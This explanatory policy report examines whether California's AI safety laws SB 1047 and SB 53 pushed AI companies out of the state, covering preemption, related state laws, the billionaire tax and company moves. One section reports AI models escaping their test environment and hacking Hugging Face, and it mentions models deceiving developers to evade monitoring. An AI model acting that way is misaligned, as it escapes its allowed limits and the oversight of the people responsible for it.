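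OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, as posted on its website, also warned that a patchwork of inconsistent rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies ignored the rules. After SB 53 became law, Lehane again argued for national rules. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it, and Meta called it a positive step.

The complaint about a patchwork has since become common among critics of state AI laws. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* objects that mandates are spreading from state to state. In the Hoover Institution's October podcast *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin described "the 50-state tollbooth problem", comparing AI companies to ships that had to keep stopping for tolls on the Rhine in medieval Germany.

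The concern that companies will face fifty different state laws is a reasonable argument for a single national law, but it conflicts with the prediction that companies would leave California. If state laws apply to every company that sells in the state, a company that leaves California but still sells there is still covered. If they apply only to companies located in the state, a company with one office has to follow only one state's law.

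A patchwork of state laws could still harm startups, because lawyers' fees for checking many states' rules are a larger burden for a company with ten employees than for Google. But a startup in Texas that sells nationwide would have to pay those fees too.

### Similar laws in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act initially differed greatly from SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank's comparison of state bills. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act closely into line with SB 53, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that New York had harmonized its rules with California's instead of adding to a patchwork of state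 laws.

Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute. The institute generally favors free markets, but Bailey called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed bills that also rely on published safety plans, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites as a sign of an emerging consensus.

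The New York and Illinois laws reduce what a developer could save by leaving California, even if SB 53 applied only to developers in the state. Suppose a large developer spends $400,000 a year on its safety plan and reports, plus $50,000 for each state whose rules it has to meet. If only California had such a law, leaving would save the company $450,000 a year. With the New York and Illinois laws also in force, leaving would save only $50,000, because those states would still require the plan and reports. Either amount is less than 1% of the $120 million a year that moving cost the large developer in the earlier example.

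To avoid all three laws, the company would have to give up customers in states that are home to about a fifth of Americans, and it might still have to write a similar plan for Europe. This reasoning applies only to duties that the states share, so the incentive to leave would return if California went much further than the others.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

A federal law could remove the incentive entirely by preempting (overriding) state rules. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order promising a national standard that would do this, and the White House published its proposed policies in March 2026. Congress had already rejected two attempts at preemption by then, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state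 AI laws, including California's.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override covered laws on AI development, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported, and SB 53 is such a law. The same month, the press reported that the White House was considering offering technology companies some preemption in return for supporting online safety bills. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* urged the companies to refuse, so even critics of state regulation disagreed about what to concede for preemption.

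None of this had displaced SB 53 by early December 2026. Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, and the two other main proposals in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

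Uncertainty about federal preemption is a reason for companies to stay where they are. Moving a headquarters is expensive and takes years to pay off, while Congress could within months override the law that prompted the move. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The first year

Little official information exists yet about how SB 53 is working. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries of incident reports, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblower complaints.

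Some basic questions about the law are also still open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety plans should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. The level of detail in the plans matters most for the cost of compliance. A company can be fined for breaking its own plan, so it has a reason to promise little, and the burden will grow if the state insists on detail. Several of the report's contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the state agency that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

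In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The state said the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

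The reason is how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

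SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. SB 1047 might have, since it counted some incidents that only increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. The episode is further evidence that SB 53 has placed little burden on developers, and it suggests the law gave OpenAI little reason to leave California.

### Calls for a stronger law

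On August 21, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents while models were still in training or testing. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin (2026) described OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI now called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

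In September, OpenAI backed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, and asked Congress for mandatory national rules (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*). That month, Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit. Moses pointed out that this left SB 53 as the only one of these laws that imposes safety duties on developers.

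OpenAI's requests are hard to reconcile with its 2024 warning, since a company that expected safety rules to drive away its engineers would be unlikely to ask for more rules. But it made the first request a month after its models had hacked another company, when it had strong reasons to look responsible. It is also large enough to absorb costs that might trouble a smaller rival. Its change of position shows that one large developer can accept stricter rules in California, but it is weak evidence about what startups would do.

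Newsom also changed position. On September 18, he ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the safety laws by mid-November (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). They had to consider auditors stationed inside the largest laboratories, independent checks of safety plans, a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and a definition of reportable incidents that would include the recent escapes. Kuang noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) that some of these ideas came from the bill he had vetoed, and that he had raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

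The order also claimed that SB 53 and California's other technology laws prove that regulation is "fully compatible" with innovation and growth. It stated that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies were in California, the same number Newsom had used in his veto message two years earlier. If the count was current, California's share of those companies had not changed since the veto. But the order gave no date or source for the count, and a list of 50 leading companies would miss most startups.

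The agencies' recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, go well beyond SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. It would require independent testing during training, development and use, and could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

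These proposals, if adopted, would test the prediction much more severely than SB 53 has. The governor's office said the baseline standards are ones that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include the small startups that SB 1047 and SB 53 did not cover, though legislators could add a size threshold. New York and Illinois would no longer have matching rules unless they followed California again. A cap on self-improvement would also regulate research inside a laboratory, so a developer might be able to escape it by moving its researchers to another state, which would not work for a condition on selling a product.

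## Companies that left California or threatened to, and their reasons

Only one AI company, Nous Research, appears to have publicly blamed SB 1047 for a move. The best-known companies to leave California since 2020 blamed high costs, housing or laws unrelated to AI. The most prominent threats to leave in 2025 and 2026 were over OpenAI's corporate restructuring and a proposed tax on billionaires.

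### The companies a16z named

In its August 2024 letter, a16z wrote that Apple, HP and Tesla had "sought refuge" from California. For HP, it cited an article about Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a server maker that separated from HP in 2015. HP itself still had its headquarters in Palo Alto. The table also includes two moves that Elon Musk announced a few weeks before the letter.

| Company | Announced | Decision | Stated reason | What stayed in California |
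|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPE | December 2020 | Move headquarters from San Jose to Houston | Lower costs and easier recruiting | San Jose campus |
| Apple | April 2021 | Build a $1 billion campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina | Expansion | Headquarters in Cupertino |
| Tesla | October 2021 | Move headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin | Expensive housing, long commutes and little room to grow | Fremont car factory and many engineers |
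| SpaceX | July 2024 | Move headquarters from Hawthorne to Texas | A state law about schools and gender identity | Hawthorne rocket factory |
| X | July 2024 | Move headquarters from San Francisco to Austin | The same law, and drug users around its office | Offices in San Jose and Palo Alto |

The three decisions a16z cited came more than two years before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Two of them show that large technology companies will move their headquarters when another state suits them better. The third, Apple's plan for a campus in North Carolina, was not a relocation. Apple promised thousands of new jobs in California the same day it announced the campus, and by the summer of 2024 it had postponed the project.

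Regulation played a part in Tesla's move. Musk first threatened to leave in May 2020, when county health officials kept the Fremont factory closed during the pandemic. In 2021 he complained about high housing costs, which state and local building rules contribute to. A closure order stops production immediately, and expensive housing makes it harder to hire almost anyone, but SB 1047 would have had neither effect on an exempt startup.

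Taxes probably mattered more to Musk personally than to Tesla. California taxes most companies on their sales in the state, so moving a headquarters saves little corporate tax. But Musk could avoid the state's tax on stock gains by living in Texas, where he had already moved in 2020. Electricity is also cheaper in Texas, but a headquarters uses little of it, so energy prices better explain where companies build factories and data centers.

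### Musk's support for SB 1047

Musk announced that SpaceX and X would leave California on July 16, 2024, the day after Newsom signed AB 1955. That law stops school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a student's gender identity or sexual orientation. TheBlaze, a conservative news site, reported that Musk called the law "the final straw" and also blamed earlier laws "attacking both families and companies".

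Musk's complaint about earlier laws could include business regulation, but not SB 1047, which the legislature had not yet passed. SpaceX also had practical reasons to leave, since it was already building and launching its largest rocket, Starship, in South Texas.

Six weeks later Musk endorsed SB 1047 (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). Fortune (2024) quoted him as calling it a "tough call" but saying that the state should regulate AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. Musk may also have welcomed a law that OpenAI opposed, since the two were fighting in court. Still, his own AI company, xAI, was based in Palo Alto and would have had to obey the law. Musk was willing to move companies out of California over laws he disliked, but he supported this bill.

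xAI has since become part of SpaceX. One of the few developers that SB 1047 would have covered therefore now belongs to a company that Musk moved to Texas. A count of headquarters might record this as California losing an AI developer, but Musk announced SpaceX's move before endorsing the bill, and for other reasons.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up a for-profit company to raise money. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganize that company to attract investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining whether the plan would protect the nonprofit's charitable assets and its safety mission.

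In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" way to save its restructuring plan, according to SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site. About $19 billion of funding depended on the restructuring, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). OpenAI replied that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave".

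Leaving California might not have freed OpenAI from supervision by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI had registered as a nonprofit in Delaware, but Bonta also supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI would have had to move much more than its executives, and by then Bonta could have gone to court.

The dispute ended on October 27, when Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring and OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California (California Attorney General, 2025). Bonta told Fortune (2025) that the state had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California".

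The written promise is weaker than that because it is subject to the directors' legal duties and to the nonprofit board's freedom to pursue its mission. The directors could therefore decide that OpenAI had to move. The nonprofit would then have to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to the move.

OpenAI signed the agreement four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, so the new law did not stop it from promising to stay in California. The agreement also attributes much of OpenAI's growth to being in the state, where it had access to "talent and ideas". OpenAI had good reason to flatter California while it needed Bonta's approval, but this explanation is consistent with research on why technology companies cluster.

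If OpenAI's executives did consider leaving, $19 billion was at stake, nearly a thousand times the $20 million a year used earlier as an illustrative cost of complying with SB 1047. The report is evidence that a large AI company might think about leaving over a state decision that threatened its whole structure, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a much smaller cost.

### The proposed tax on billionaires

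The largest group of departures followed an October 2025 proposal by a health care union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, for a one-time tax of 5 percent on the worldwide wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. The proposal became Proposition 40 on the November 2026 ballot.

The tax would have applied to people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. The union had first chosen January 1, 2025, which would have made it too late to avoid the tax by moving, according to *The Union that May Have Broken California*, an article by the California Policy Center, which opposed the tax. The union changed the date on November 26, 2025, because it feared a court would reject the earlier one, and this gave billionaires about five weeks to leave.

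Six of California's 214 billionaires reportedly left the state, according to *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026). They were the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, the former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick, the car-loan businessman Don Hankey and the film director Steven Spielberg. Spielberg's representative said he had long planned to move to New York to be near family. The venture capitalist David Sacks also left, but he might not have owed the proposed wealth tax, because his reported wealth was between $250 million and $2 billion.

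The table shows what happened to the companies and funds of the technology figures most often mentioned in the debate.

| Person | Personal decision | Company or fund |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | Left for Florida | Registered a family office and other private organizations in Delaware; Google's headquarters stayed |
| Sergey Brin | Left for the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe and also bought a home in Miami | Transferred private entities to other states; Google's headquarters stayed |
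| Peter Thiel | Left for Florida, but kept a home in Los Angeles | Thiel Capital opened a Miami office |
| David Sacks | Left California | Craft Ventures opened an office in Austin |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Threatened to leave, then agreed to stay | Meta's headquarters stayed |

Page's case shows that organizations can change their state of registration without the people behind them moving there. *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (Lake, 2026) reported that the family office, Koop, and three other organizations linked to Page changed their registration from California to Delaware in December 2025. Page was buying houses in Miami. Brin also moved entities on paper, according to the news story *Big Tech billionaires spur exodus from Calif* (2026).

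Craft Ventures comes closest to the loss of an investor that a16z and NVCA had warned about. Munis wrote that the firm moved to Austin, while the California Policy Center wrote only that it opened an office there. Even a full move would not by itself take money away from Californian startups. The Center expects such investors to meet and fund more founders elsewhere, which is plausible but would take years to show.

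It also noted that Google began filling an empty tower in Austin as its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were leaving California, and suggested that the two would prefer to work with employees outside the state. But Page and Brin no longer run Google day to day, and the company had an ordinary reason to use an empty building.

Zuckerberg's threat was also to leave the state himself, not to move Meta, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (2026). In October, Meta's board approved a plan to create new shares that Zuckerberg could sell to pay the tax, in return for a promise to stay for eight years, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over proposed billionaire tax, Meta says*. Munis had mentioned reports in March that Zuckerberg had already left, so early accounts of departures can be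 wrong.

Other technology billionaires stayed without a deal. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the weapons maker Anduril, opposed the tax but wanted to "fight" for the state, according to *As Sergey Brin, Larry Page and the ultra-rich flee California* (Burleigh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters that leaving had never crossed his mind (Fortune, 2026).

### What the tax shows about an AI law

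Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, calculated that the confirmed departures of fewer than 3 percent of the state's billionaires had removed 28.6 percent of the wealth the state could have taxed. They estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion, compared with the $100 billion its supporters expected, and that the state would lose more in future income tax than the tax raised. Their central estimate was a net loss of $38.9 billion.

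The loss depends on how much income tax the departing billionaires had been paying and on whether they stay away. Lin (2026) reported in *California's billionaire tax could leave the state $39 billion poorer* that the economists who designed the tax replied that Jaros and Rauh assumed losses that would not last. Both sides accept that some very rich people moved, which is good evidence for the budget worry described at the start.

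But the tax created a much stronger incentive to leave than anything in SB 1047. Page would have owed nearly $15 billion, more than 700 times the large developer's illustrative compliance cost for a year. A person could also avoid the tax completely by leaving before a fixed date, while an AI developer that left California might still have been subject to SB 1047. Exempt startups had no obligations under the bill to avoid.

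The billionaires also left before anyone had voted, so a proposal can drive people away without becoming law. They left early because anyone who waited for the result would have missed the cutoff date. SB 1047 was before the legislature for more than six months, and no comparable group of founders left, though founders had less reason to hurry.

Voters rejected the tax in November 2026 by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, in the count reported in Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets and which only another public vote can undo, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). The union has said it will try again in 2028.

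*California wants to tax billionaires* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Emil Barr, a 23-year-old millionaire in Ohio and cofounder of the startup Flashpass, canceled a move to San Francisco partly because of the proposed billionaire tax. Barr would not have owed the tax, but he feared that broader wealth taxes would follow. His decision resembles what opponents of SB 1047 had predicted for small companies. It is a single case, however, and the state's share of venture deals gives no sign that many founders did the same.

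### AI safety rules as a reason for leaving

The only clear example of an AI company blaming SB 1047 for a relocation is Nous Research, whose founder reported the move in a message under the September 2024 *Open Letter* to Newsom. This supports the prediction, and it came from a startup rather than a large developer. But the letter was written to obtain a veto, and the message does not show how many jobs were involved or whether the company finished moving after Newsom vetoed the bill.

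The next closest case is Haltia.AI, whose founders said from Dubai in May 2024 that SB 1047 would push AI companies toward the United Arab Emirates. They called the requirements "practically impossible for startups to meet" in a press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy's *California’s AI Bill Stalls Innovation* (2024) reprinted. The bill did not yet have its $100 million threshold, so the complaint was more reasonable than it would have been in August. But Haltia.AI was not leaving California. It had its headquarters in Delaware and a subsidiary in the Emirates, the country it was promoting, according to Crowdfund Insider's *California to Undermine Artificial Intelligence [AI] Innovation with New Legislation (SB 1047)*.

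There is no prominent case of an AI company or investment fund leaving California because of SB 53, or because of AI safety rules in general. This is fairly good evidence that large companies have not left for those reasons, since people would almost certainly have noticed, and a large developer that wanted to weaken the law would have had good reason to publicize its move. It is much weaker evidence about small companies, because a five-person startup could easily have left without press coverage, or told reporters about rent when it was also worried about regulation.

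### AI companies that expanded in the Bay Area

OpenAI was adding offices in San Francisco while it warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers away. It had already leased 486,600 square feet from Uber, the city's largest office deal since 2018, and added another 315,000 square feet in 2024, according to Hoodline. At 200 square feet per person, the two spaces together would hold about 4,000 people. In its 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI said it would keep hiring and expand its offices in the state.

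Other AI companies also chose California. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco. Databricks, already based in the city, promised in March 2025 to invest $1 billion there over three years. The French developer Mistral opened an office in Palo Alto.

Laws were probably not the main reason for these decisions either. Companies wanted to be near AI researchers and investors, and San Francisco had so many empty offices after the pandemic that large tenants could get good terms. Cheap offices may have offset part of the cost of being in California, though they didn't lower employees' housing costs.

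A lease is better evidence of a company's plans than a warning in a letter, because it commits the company to years of rent. But OpenAI signed both of these leases before SB 53 existed, and it could afford to abandon one. The leases also don't show what a five-person startup would do, since it can rent desks by the month and leave easily.
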